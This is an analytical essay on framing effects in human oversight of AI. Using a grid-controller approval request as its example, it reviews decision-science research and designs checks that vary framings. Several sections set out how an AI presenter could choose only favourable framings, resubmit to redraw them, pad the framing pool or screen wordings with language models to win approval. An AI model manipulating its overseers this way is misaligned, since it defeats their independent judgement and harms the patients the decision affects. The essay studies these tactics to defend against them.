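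The grid request is closer to the mug case than to the energy bill case, because its two options are equal on average and no further calculation shows which is better. If the fact base showed that a second controller kept more clinics powered in every possible shortage and had no drawbacks, an overseer who still chose the first would be making the energy customer's mistake.

The economic method has defenders. In *On the Econ within*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2016), whose work Infante and colleagues criticise, questions their claims that corrected preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of satisfying those preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* drops the psychologically strange inner agent and relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together,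 not how the person reasons. But consistency alone may not settle the verdict, because an overseer who always approves the controller is as consistent as one who always rejects it.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of this criticism but thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's rule survives it. On Thoma's account, people start with desires about the features of their options, such as wanting a snack to be cheap, healthy and tasty, and construct an overall preference by weighing these against one another. The desires are often too vague to fix a single correct weighting. If someone picks the healthy, expensive snack in one setting and the cheap, unhealthy one in another, both choices may be acceptable ways of weighing the same desires.

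This explains why Bernheim and Rangel's rule can treat unanimous choices differently from conflicting ones without assuming a hidden preference. If a person chooses the same option in every setting, that option probably serves their desires better, however they weigh them. If their choices conflict, there may be no fact about which option serves their desires better. Thoma would set a choice aside as a mistake only on clear evidence, because otherwise an economist could override people's judgement on little more than a guess.

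Part of Thoma's argument applies less well to overseers. Thoma wants economists to respect people's own views of their interests, but the controller affects the clinics' patients far more than it affects the overseer. Patients have no reason to accept an unstable approval out of respect for the overseer. Thoma's claim that there may be no hidden verdict to recover still applies.

### When different framings bring out different reasons

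The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that it can be rational to value an outcome differently under different descriptions, even when one knows that they describe the same outcome. His example is Agamemnon in Aeschylus's play. The goddess Artemis has stopped the winds, and Agamemnon can free the Greek fleet only by sacrificing his daughter. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

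Bermúdez argues that Agamemnon is not simply confused and need not settle on one description, because each brings out a real reason and a complicated decision calls for attention to all the reasons. Someone who thought only of the goddess, or only of the daughter, would understand the decision less well. Agamemnon also knows that both descriptions fit the same act, whereas people given the disease problem usually don't notice that its two versions describe the same outcomes.

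Bermúdez's argument supports showing overseers several framings, because a single one may lead them to overlook an important reason. It also gives a reason not to treat every changed verdict as a failure, since the second framing may have helped the overseer notice something important.

Bermúdez's argument applies to fewer cases in a well-run check than in tragedies like Agamemnon's. "Following Artemis's will" and "murdering his daughter" each leave out a fact that the other includes. Framings written from the same set of facts would include both, and could differ only in emphasis, order or wording, though those differences can still direct attention. The argument also doesn't establish what Agamemnon should do, and an overseer eventually has to approve or reject.

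In their commentary on Bermúdez, *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie trace the issue to completeness, the assumption in standard decision theory that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them exactly equal in value. Taken literally, this means that everyone has an exact price for every object, down to the smallest fraction of a cent, which Sher and McKenzie consider unreasonable. If preferences are incomplete, a person can choose differently under different framings and never choose an option that is definitely worse. Sher and McKenzie distinguish two main sources of incomplete preferences, imprecise values and conflicting values, which have different consequences for an overseer.

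### Three readings of a changed verdict

The simplest explanation for a changed verdict is a factual error. An overseer may have rejected the controller because they took "keep 200 powered" to mean at least 200. In that case, designers can set aside the mistaken verdict as less reliable than the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if there is evidence of the error apart from the choices themselves. If someone chooses differently when part of the information is given in writing instead of aloud, and the room was too dark to read in, they would rely on the choice made after hearing everything aloud.

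A short factual quiz can provide this evidence for an overseer. Thoma describes Bernheim's later two-part test for a mistake. The person must have misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the available information, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. If an overseer misread the number but would have rejected the controller anyway, the misreading was harmless.

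Asking overseers which framing they trust more is less useful. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the answer is another choice, made under its own conditions, and could conflict with the earlier ones. To give it priority, designers would need a reason to trust it over the original verdicts, and asking the overseer for that reason would only produce a further choice.

The overseer may instead have no settled preference. Sher and McKenzie give the example of someone who values a mug at between $5 and $10, with no single price at which keeping it and selling it are equally good. An overseer might similarly be sure that the manual procedure is better if it keeps 350 clinics powered, and that the controller is better if the procedure keeps only 50 powered, but have no firm view at 200. Improving one option slightly can reveal this. If the overseer had found the two options exactly equal, raising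 the procedure's figure from 200 to 210 would produce a rejection under every framing. An overseer with a vague preference may still give either verdict.

In that case, neither verdict is a mistake. Sher and McKenzie consider framing effects of this kind neither good nor bad in a one-off choice, as long as the person never picks an option that is definitely worse. But oversight is meant to provide a judgement independent of the AI system. If the overseer approves only because the system used the loss framing, the system has in effect made the decision. The approval is then no evidence that the controller is better, even though the overseer was rational.

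Repeated requests make this more serious. Suppose a manual procedure keeps 210 clinics powered, and an overseer with no settled preference approves replacing it with the controller. Later, under a different framing, the overseer also approves replacing the controller with an older manual procedure that keeps 200 powered. Each verdict was defensible by itself, but together they leave ten more clinics without power in every shortage. A presenter who chose the framings could cause this deliberately.

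Finally, the overseer may have a real conflict of values. Sher and McKenzie use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. He may have strong and precise views about his duties as a son and as a citizen, but no principle for deciding between them. Suppose the manual procedure protects the same 200 clinics in every shortage. An overseer might believe both that it is unfair to abandon the same 400 clinics each time and that a region should never risk losing all its clinics at once. The loss framing brings to mind the first belief, which favours the controller, while the gain framing brings to mind the second, which favours the manual procedure.

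In this case each verdict rests on a good reason but leaves another one out. Discarding either verdict as an error would hide a reason that matters to the decision, and explaining the numbers better won't remove the conflict. An approval given after reading only the loss framing is still a poor basis for action, because the overseer hasn't weighed the risk of losing every clinic. The disagreement may also be about something a single overseer has no authority to settle, such as how a region should share its electricity.

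These explanations can be hard to tell apart, and several may apply to the same panel. Approval rates alone don't show how many overseers misread a number, had no firm view or were torn between fairness and safety. Factual errors are the easiest to identify, because designers can compare an overseer's answers with the fact base. To separate vague preferences from conflicting values, designers would have to ask overseers for their reasons, which people sometimes invent after choosing.

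## Which features of the framing to vary

A framing set can hold only a few of the many ways to present a request, so its designers have to choose which features to vary. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted the framings that psychologists had studied into three types:

- Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem.
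- Attribute framing gives one attribute a positive or a negative label, as in "80% lean" and "20% fat".
- Goal framing stresses either the benefits of doing something or the harms of not doing it.

All three concern wording. A presenter may also control the order of the material, the default, the other options offered, and sometimes the form of the answer.

### Words and numbers

Gain and loss wording has the best-documented effect. Kühberger puts it at about 0.6 standard deviations for choices like the disease problem, which is equivalent to raising the share who pick an option from 36% to 64%. A replication project across many laboratories and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries produced similar estimates. In prospect theory, the effect comes from the shift in reference point.

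*Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* discusses evidence that gain and loss wording has a smaller effect for extreme probabilities, such as 1% or 99%, than for moderate ones. The wording may therefore matter more for the grid request, with its one-third chance, than for a request that carries a 1% risk of a blackout.

Attribute labels involve no gamble, so prospect theory's account of risk doesn't cover them, and most researchers explain their effects by association instead. The studies of food labels suggest that these labels may change opinions more than decisions. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, had 750 people play recruiters who chose candidates with the help of an AI tool. Framing the tool's recommendations positively, negatively or neutrally made no significant difference, although a small effect could have gone undetected.

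Wording has a modest effect on moral judgements. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When each person saw one framing, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. Overseers who judge whether an action is morally acceptable may therefore be less susceptible to wording than overseers who pick one of two plans. Goal framing has an even smaller effect, about 0.1 standard deviations in the earlier meta-analyses that Kühberger cites.

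Numbers can appear as counts, percentages or rates. A risk of 1 in 1,000 may sound worse than 0.1 in 100 if readers pay more attention to the first number than to the second. Kühberger describes the study of many variations, which also used fractions, percentages and words for probabilities, and the gain–loss effect survived almost all of the changes. Changing the number format is therefore unlikely to remove that effect, but it might still change verdicts by itself.

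### Order, defaults and the options on offer

An overseer can judge the rest of a request against whatever comes first, and a tired overseer may not reach the end. It is unclear how much this matters for approvals, because Hossain and colleagues found only weak evidence of an effect when they tested a rearranged interface.

Defaults have a larger effect. Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Columbia Business School reports that defaults shifted decisions by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, which is about 27 percentage points in an evenly balanced choice between two options. The results varied widely, and two studies found the opposite effect. People may take the default as advice, see it as something they already have and would lose, or not bother to change it.

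Describing an option as the current arrangement can have a similar effect even if nothing is preselected. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated this status quo bias in 1988. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of their questions with 627 Americans. One question was how a safety commission should divide its budget between cars and highways. Some participants saw four possible splits, none described as current, while others were told that one of the four was the current split.

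Every split was more popular when presented as the current arrangement than when presented as a change from it, by at least 0.44 on a scale similar to standard deviations. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 for job offers and from 0.16 to 0.47 for investments. There was no consistent effect for the colour of a car on order, although the original study had found one for every colour.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car was different because changing its colour costs almost nothing and the buyer knows exactly what the result will be. If so, status quo bias should be strong for the grid, where replacing a working procedure is expensive and the results are uncertain. But some of the overseers' reluctance to replace it would then be sound judgement.

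People also tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. A 2020 replication with 313 people confirmed a classic demonstration of this bias from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was weaker for decisions than for moral judgements and blame.

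A test for omission bias needs one framing in which answering "no" stops the plan and another in which it lets the plan go ahead. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 such pairs for AI models in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first framing, the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend will do it unless stopped, and the question is whether to intervene. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive in the first framing and dead in the second.

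The eight models answered "no" to both framings in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, which Lee and colleagues had selected for being contentious. A check that compared only the words of the answers would have counted these pairs of answers as agreement. Designers need to compare the outcomes the answers would bring about.

A presenter can also influence which options overseers compare. An overseer who reads only about the controller may compare its one-third chance of success with perfect service instead of with the manual procedure. What people see together can greatly affect their choices, as it did when Tversky and Kahneman added up the bets for their participants.

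Adding an inferior option could also affect the verdict. The presenter might include an older controller that costs the same as the new one but has only a one-quarter chance of keeping every clinic powered. Few overseers would want it, but it gives them an easy comparison that favors the new controller. Slovic cites an argument that people look for such comparisons because being better than another option on every count is a compelling reason to choose something.

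### Choosing, pricing and rating

Before their casino study, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a laboratory version with 173 students (*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, 1971). In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Students chose one bet from each pair, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

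Across six pairs, the students chose the safer bet about half the time. But 73% of them priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because students chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, but did the opposite in only 3.1%.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, while people who choose between bets have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, people set a higher price on the long shot but didn't choose it more often. The size of the possible losses affected people's choices but not their prices.

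More generally, Slovic argues that people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as the answer. When the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

People also seem to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they fill in a figure to make the options equal. In another study that Slovic describes, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. An overseer might likewise choose the safer of two plans, but favour the cheaper one when asked what cost would be acceptable.

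The form of the answer may not explain all the reversals between bets. The students saw bets in pairs when choosing but one at a time when pricing, so some reversals could come from whether they judged the bets together or separately.

### Which features to test first

Designers can set priorities by first dropping any feature they can't safely vary without changing the facts. They can then rank the rest by multiplying the shift in approval they expect for this kind of decision by the chance that the presenter can set the feature. The product is roughly how many percentage points the presenter could gain. If gain and loss wording shifts approval by 25 points and the presenter always writes the request, the product is 25. If a preselected answer shifts approval by 27 points but the presenter controls the form only a third of the time, the product is 9.

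For the grid, the rule excludes three features. Designers can't tell overseers that the controller will go ahead unless the overseers stop it, because nobody has scheduled the change. Leaving out the manual procedure would remove facts, and adding an older controller would change the decision. Designers should also set the form of the answer themselves.

The ranking below assumes that the presenter controls the five remaining features.

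| Rank | Feature | Two versions | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gains or losses | 200 clinics powered, or 400 without power | Large effect in choices with the same numbers |
| 2 | Preselected answer | "Reject" ticked, or "approve" ticked | Large average effect, but mostly from other kinds of decision |
| 3 | Order | Manual procedure first, or controller first | Uncertain effect, but safe to vary |
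| 4 | Label for test results | Tests failed, or tests passed | Little sign of an effect on decisions |
| 5 | Number format | Counts, or percentages | Unknown effect, and rounding can change the facts |

The last three ranks are close, and a pilot with the real overseers could change them. Such a pilot could follow Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002), who gave 102 people both framings of each of the three types in the original typology, in two sessions a week apart.

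Removing a feature's influence can be better than testing it. If the designers control the approval form, they can leave both answers unticked and drop the second row of the table.

### Features in combination

Changing two features together can reverse a verdict even if changing either one alone does not. Suppose overseers decide by majority, and their approval rates for the controller are as follows.

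| | Manual procedure first | Controller first |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed 3 of 100 tests" | 42% | 46% |
| "Passed 97 of 100 tests" | 47% | 58% |

Designers who start with the top-left framing and change one feature at a time will see three majorities against the controller. They will miss the fourth framing, which changes both features and gets 58% approval, so they might wrongly conclude that the verdict doesn't depend on the framing. A presenter could then win approval by using the fourth framing. If the effects of the two features added up, its approval would be 51%, already a majority. The other 7 points come from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the other.

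Features of a framing can interact strongly. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) studied 81 variants of the gain–loss comparison, which differed in whether the descriptions gave good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. They found that the usual framing effect could grow, disappear or reverse, depending on the combination.

The surest way to find interactions is a full factorial design, which uses every combination of features. Five features with two versions each make 2⁵ = 32 framings. Each verdict provides information about all five features, so the design doesn't need 32 times as many overseers. Detecting a difference between 55% and 65% approval takes about 746 verdicts, half for each version of a feature. The same 746 verdicts can measure all five features, with about 23 verdicts per framing, while testing each feature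 on separate overseers would take 3,730. Detecting an interaction in which one feature changes another's effect by 10 points takes roughly four times as many verdicts as detecting a 10-point effect of a single feature.

Writing 32 framings and certifying that they are equivalent is the greater burden. A fractional factorial design uses only a planned subset of them. In the design below, a plus marks the second version of each feature in the ranking table.

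| Framing | A: gains or losses | B: preselected answer | C: order | D: test label | E: number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + |

The first three columns contain every combination of A, B and C. Designers fill in the other columns by multiplying signs, so that D = A × B and E = A × C. Each version of each feature appears in four framings. Subtracting the average approval in a feature's four minus framings from the average in its four plus framings gives its main effect, which is its average effect across the other features.

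The drawback is that column D also represents the interaction between A and B. If a ticked "approve" box has more influence when the wording is about losses, the difference will look like an effect of the test label. This is a resolution III design (a term explained in JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs*), meaning that main effects can be told apart from one another but not from some interactions between two features. Here every main effect has at least one interaction that could be mistaken for it.

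If the test label seems to have a surprisingly large effect, the designers should run more framings before attributing the effect to it. A set of 16 framings, with the fifth feature set to the product of the other four, can separate all five main effects and all ten two-way interactions if interactions among three or more features are negligible.

Varying only the wording of a question can mix up a model's bias towards a word with its bias towards that word's position. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten AI models about moral dilemmas, using questions such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". Consistent answers should switch between "yes" and "no" when the question switches. With "yes" printed first, one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values indicate a pull towards "no". Huang also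 varied the order of the answers, which split this bias into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for its position.

GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model showed a bias of +0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this. People may not have the same biases, but a check on people could also miss biases that cancel each other out.

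### Whether to publish the list

If the designers publish the features they test, a presenter can try to sway the overseer with others, such as metaphors. An overseer's consistency on one feature may reveal little about their consistency on another. Thibodeau and Flusberg, in *Are all Framing Effects Created Equal?*, gave people in the United States and India a risky-choice framing task and a metaphor task, and found no relationship between their results on the two. An overseer who gives the same verdict whether a decision is described in terms of gains or losses might still be swayed by a request that calls the controller a "safety net".

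Keeping the list secret has drawbacks too. Outsiders couldn't check whether the framings were equivalent, or whether the designers had left out a feature that would have changed the result. Overseers who don't know how the designers chose the wording may also read meaning into it. The list might not stay secret anyway, since an AI system that submits hundreds of requests could infer some of the tested features from the outcomes.

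As a compromise, designers could publish a large pool of features and the rule for drawing from it, but draw only after the presenter has submitted the request. Once each decision is final, they could publish the framings they used. Psychologists already sample from large pools. *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* describes building many tiny studies from a much larger collection of possible combinations, which gives more precise estimates than using the same total sample on fewer conditions.

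A presenter could still look for features outside the pool. To make this riskier, designers could add a few secret features, give an outside auditor a sealed list of them before the first request, and publish the list after a fixed period. Until then, everyone else would have to trust the auditor. Even with this safeguard, features that nobody had thought of would remain untested.

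## How a presenter can select framings that all favour one verdict

Once designers have a pool of equivalent framings, someone has to choose the few that overseers will see. If the presenter chooses them, a request can pass the check even when the overseer's verdict depends heavily on the framing.

### Four framings that agree

Let F be the pool of equivalent framings for one decision, and assume for now that an overseer always gives the same verdict when shown the same framing. F then splits into A, the framings that would lead the overseer to approve, and R, those that would lead the overseer to reject. The check shows the overseer k framings and reports a frame-invariant verdict if all k verdicts match.

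A presenter who wants approval and can tell which framings are in A needs only k of them, however large R is. If 990 framings in a pool of 1,000 led to rejection, a presenter who knew the other ten could still choose a set of four from them and pass every time.

In the grid case, the AI system might submit these four descriptions of a shortage, each followed by "Do you approve the controller?":

1. The manual procedure will leave exactly 400 of the 600 clinics without power. With the automatic controller, there is a one-third chance that no clinic loses power and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do.
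2. With the automatic controller, there is a two-thirds chance that all 600 clinics lose power and a one-third chance that none does. The manual procedure will leave exactly 400 of them without power.
3. Exactly two thirds of the region's 600 clinics will lose power under the manual procedure. Under the automatic controller, the chance that every clinic loses power is 2 in 3, and the chance that none does is 1 in 3.
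4. If the automatic controller is in charge, all 600 clinics will have a power cut with probability 2/3, and none will with probability 1/3. If the manual procedure is in charge, exactly 400 will have a power cut.

All four framings describe both options by the clinics that lose power, so the feature with the best-documented effect never changes. The set still looks varied because the order, the number format and some of the vocabulary change. Overseers who would reject the controller under the gain framing may approve it all four times because they never see that framing, so their four matching verdicts provide little more evidence than one would.

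Designers could require at least one gain framing in every set. That would stop this selection, but the presenter could still list the controller first in every framing or exploit any other feature the rule doesn't cover.

People sometimes seem to choose wording for their own benefit. In an experiment from *Playing with words* (2021), participants who stood to receive money from another player chose whether that player's options would be described with the word "steal" or "boost". Those who chose "steal" were more likely to expect a higher payoff. This is consistent with choosing the word strategically, although someone who preferred it for another reason might also have expected more money.

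### Drawing framings at random

Designers can take the choice away from the presenter by drawing framings at random. Suppose an overseer has approved the controller under the presenter's own framing, and let p be the share of the pool under which the same overseer would reject it. A random framing fails to reveal this with probability 1 − p, so k independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^k

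If p is 10%, four framings miss the reversal about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Reducing the miss rate below 5% takes 29 framings, because 0.9²⁸ is about 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ about 4.7%.

| Share of the pool that reverses the verdict | Chance that four framings miss it | Framings needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5 |
| 25% | 32% | 11 |
| 10% | 66% | 29 |
| 5% | 81% | 59 |
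| 1% | 96% | 299 |

The formula also shows that a few matching verdicts rule out little. If four random framings all produce approval, designers can be 95% confident only that p is below about 53%. An overseer who would reject the controller under half the pool could still have given those verdicts. After 29 matching verdicts, the limit falls to about 10%.

These figures assume that the pool is fixed before the draw and that the presenter cannot influence or repeat the draw, as with the coin toss. If half the pool would reverse the verdict, a request has a 6% chance of passing with four random framings. But if the presenter can get a new draw by withdrawing and resubmitting the request, the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is about 72%. Designers therefore need a rule that a resubmitted request keeps its original framings.

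The figures also hold only if verdicts are stable. With an error rate of 10%, an overseer who is unaffected by framing would approve all 29 framings only 5% of the time, so a sample large enough to find a rare reversal would almost always produce a false alarm. An overseer is also unlikely to read 29 versions of one request without being influenced by the earlier ones. Designers can spread the framings over many overseers, but they would then measure how framing affects the group rather than any one person.

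### The choice of pool

The bound depends on p, which depends on the framings in the pool. Suppose designers write ten gain framings and ten loss framings, and an overseer approves the controller under every loss framing and rejects it under every gain framing. Half the framings in the pool reverse the approval. If someone adds 80 more paraphrases of the loss framing, that share drops to 10%, and the chance that four random framings miss the reversal rises from 6% to 66%, even though the overseer hasn't changed. A presenter who can add framings to the pool may therefore be able to hide the reversal without interfering with the draw.

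Designers can prevent this kind of padding by choosing between gain and loss wording with equal probability before picking a paraphrase. They still have to decide how many versions of each feature to include, and no fact about language determines the right number. For example, adding a third version that gives both numbers reduces gain wording's share of the draws from half to a third.

Framings sampled from the way people usually describe such decisions can still be slanted. Grid engineers, for example, might routinely report how many customers lost power rather than how many kept it. A language model could generate hundreds of framings, but their distribution would depend on the model and its instructions.

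Choosing framings at random can leave this problem in place. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2023) asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for their data. It randomly varied the default and whether the listed prices ran from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. The lower list reduced people's valuations by 37% to 53%.

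As a benchmark, Lin and Strulov-Shlain averaged the valuations over all the versions to approximate a firm that picks one at random. Averaging removes the firm's influence but not that of the researchers who chose the versions. If they had included a list from $100 to $150, the average would presumably have been higher.

*Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020) shows more clearly how much it matters who writes the materials. Fifteen research teams independently designed studies of the same five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit cognition, and more than 15,000 participants were randomly assigned to the versions. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The teams' skill explained practically none of the variation.

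The teams designed whole studies rather than equivalent wordings, so framings written from one set of facts should produce less varied results. But other scientists' predictions correlated significantly with the actual results, so someone choosing among materials may be able to guess in advance which ones will favour a particular answer.

Recruiting independent authors would spread this influence over more people, but it wouldn't create a natural distribution of framings. Designers can still report a result such as "with 95% confidence, fewer than 10% of the framings in this pool reverse the verdict". The claim is useful if others can see the pool and judge whether it is sensible.

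### Searching for a reversal

Designers can look for the framing most likely to reverse the verdict instead of drawing framings at random. If overseers have approved the controller, a person or an AI model searches the equivalent framings for one that would make them reject it.

Finding an equivalent framing that reverses the verdict proves that the verdict is not frame-invariant, provided the reversal isn't noise. One such framing is enough, however the designers weighted the pool. But the search doesn't estimate p, because the framing it found could be one of many or the only one.

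A failed search proves much less, because the searcher may have been unskilled or stopped too early. Only testing every framing in the pool would settle the question, and only for that pool. Random sampling, by contrast, puts a limit on how common reversals are when the verdicts match, but it can easily miss a rare framing that reverses the verdict.

Search can be far more efficient than random sampling when few framings reverse the verdict. If 1% of the pool reverses it, a random sample needs 299 framings to have a 95% chance of including one that does. If a searcher can pick out a shortlist in which 10% reverse it, a random sample from that shortlist needs only 29. The searcher also has an advantage over the presenter, because the searcher needs only one unfavourable framing, while the presenter needs a full set of favourable ones.

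A search may mistake noise for a reversal. If designers try 50 framings on overseers who would always approve but make errors 10% of the time, they should expect about five rejections by chance. They would need to retest the most promising framings on new overseers. They should also keep the results separate from those of the random draws, because including framings chosen for their effect would inflate the estimate of p. The fallback rule should specify whether a disagreement that designers deliberately provoked counts against a request.

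### Language models as test readers

Both the presenter and the searcher need to predict how overseers will react. If they did this by experiment, they would need 373 overseers per framing to detect a 10-point gap, so testing 100 framings would take more than 37,000 verdicts.

A cheaper method is to ask language models to stand in for human readers, as Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, propose. The team, from Google Research, Harvard and the University of Chicago, studied a sender who wants to influence a receiver's action. Their model works as follows:

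1. The receiver is unsure which of several states of the world is true. For example, a judge may not know whether a defendant is guilty.
2. Before learning the true state, the sender chooses a framing c. This gives the receiver a starting belief μ_c = ℓ(c), where ℓ is a function that turns framings into beliefs. The sender can choose c but cannot change ℓ.
3. The sender learns the true state and sends a signal, such as a recommendation, following a rule that the receiver knows.
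4. The receiver updates the starting belief using Bayes' theorem, then takes the action that seems best.

A courtroom example shows how much a small change in belief can matter. A prosecutor always recommends convicting guilty defendants and recommends convicting innocent ones half the time. (The paper's description swaps guilty and innocent, but its figures fit only this version.) If the judge starts out 33% sure of guilt, a recommendation to convict raises this to

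0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5) ≈ 49.6%

If the judge starts with a 33% belief that a defendant is guilty, a recommendation to convict raises that belief to just under half, so the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor's language first raises the starting belief to one third, the same recommendation raises it to exactly 50%. Ties in the model go in the prosecutor's favour, so the judge follows every recommendation to convict and convicts about two thirds of defendants.

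Dütting and colleagues prove that jumps like this are the normal case when the signalling rule is fixed and at least one signal can occur in every state. In a close decision, a framing may therefore change the verdict by shifting an overseer's beliefs only slightly. But a tiny error by the presenter in predicting those beliefs could leave the overseer on the wrong side of the threshold.

The sender also never gains by choosing framings at random, because a random mixture of framings cannot do better than the best framing in it. Designers who want framings drawn at random will therefore have to require it.

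Finding the best framing is NP-hard when the signalling rule is fixed and the presenter can induce any belief, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This difficulty gives overseers little protection, because a presenter only needs framings that win approval. If the list of candidates is short, the presenter can also evaluate each one in turn. Dütting and colleagues find that the problem becomes easier when the presenter can choose the signalling rule as well, and that small prediction errors then make little difference to the result.

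The experiment used an invented clothing brand that wanted to attract fashion-conscious shoppers. Its starting slogan and product description came from the outdoor company Patagonia. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 estimated how likely these shoppers would be to see the products as stylish or merely practical, and as durable or not. To check the estimates, 55 people compared the same categories in pairs. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human average, and Claude's put the categories in the same order.

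The team then had language models rewrite the text repeatedly. After each rewrite, GPT-5.2 estimated the readers' beliefs, a model scored the text for accuracy, and software calculated the brand's expected payoff. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude produced versions that scored higher than the original.

These gains are predictions, because the 55 people read only the original text. The rewritten versions are also not strictly equivalent to the original, since the instructions allowed the models to leave facts out. The theory treats framing as changing beliefs about the world, but both framings of the grid request give the same probabilities, and overseers may differ in how they feel about losses rather than in what they believe. So the experiment doesn't establish that a model could find a persuasive set of equivalent framings for the grid request.

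It does suggest that searching for candidate framings has become cheap. Dütting and colleagues observe that optimising a framing used to require slow, costly methods such as focus groups. A presenter can now screen hundreds of wordings with a language model and test only the most promising ones on people. Designers searching for reversals can save time and money in the same way.

How well this works depends on how closely models predict people's reactions. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their views. In each pair, only one reply had changed the original poster's mind. The models judged each reply separately and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

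That is harder than predicting a group's average belief, because each poster was one person. Models and people agreed on some strong cues, such as the length of a reply, but differed on subtler ones. For instance, new material persuaded people more often, while the models favoured replies close to the original post. Models may therefore be better at predicting large, familiar effects than at choosing between close paraphrases. Asking several models may not help much, because they agreed with one another far more than with people.

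### What the presenter has to know about overseers

A presenter needs to know only about the disease problem to select the four loss framings, and nobody can withhold that knowledge because it has been public since 1981.

Information about individual overseers might help the presenter choose more effective framings, but the privacy study suggests that the gain can be small. Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that the low price list with data sharing as the default was the combination that lowered valuations most for most people. However, the low list also raised the share of people who gave extremely high valuations, or refused to sell at any price, from 15.5% to 21.2%. A firm that could identify these people in advance might show them the higher list.

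Much larger experiments on political persuasion also found that personal information made AI models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk with AI models about political issues. Giving a model information about the person, such as their initial attitude or demographics, increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method of personalisation added more than one point.

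Other evidence is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to up to nine personal attributes did no better on average than a good generic message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, although it might have done so without that information. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so a presenter who relies on inaccurate information could be less persuasive than one who doesn't personalise.

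Hiding overseers' profiles is therefore worth doing if it is easy, but it won't prevent a presenter from exploiting effects that most people share. The presenter may also learn personal details from the conversation itself. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in persuasive dialogues, describes a model that adapted its argument after a client mentioned being a "lab tech". In another dialogue, a client complained that protests block traffic, and the model inferred that practical arguments would work better than abstract principles. Restricting a presenter to a single written request would give it fewer such clues.

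The overseers' past verdicts are probably more useful to a presenter than their profiles. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They then had AI systems generate at least 12 replies at every turn and use the one with the largest predicted change. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for two open-source models, but by only about 0.6 points for commercial ones.

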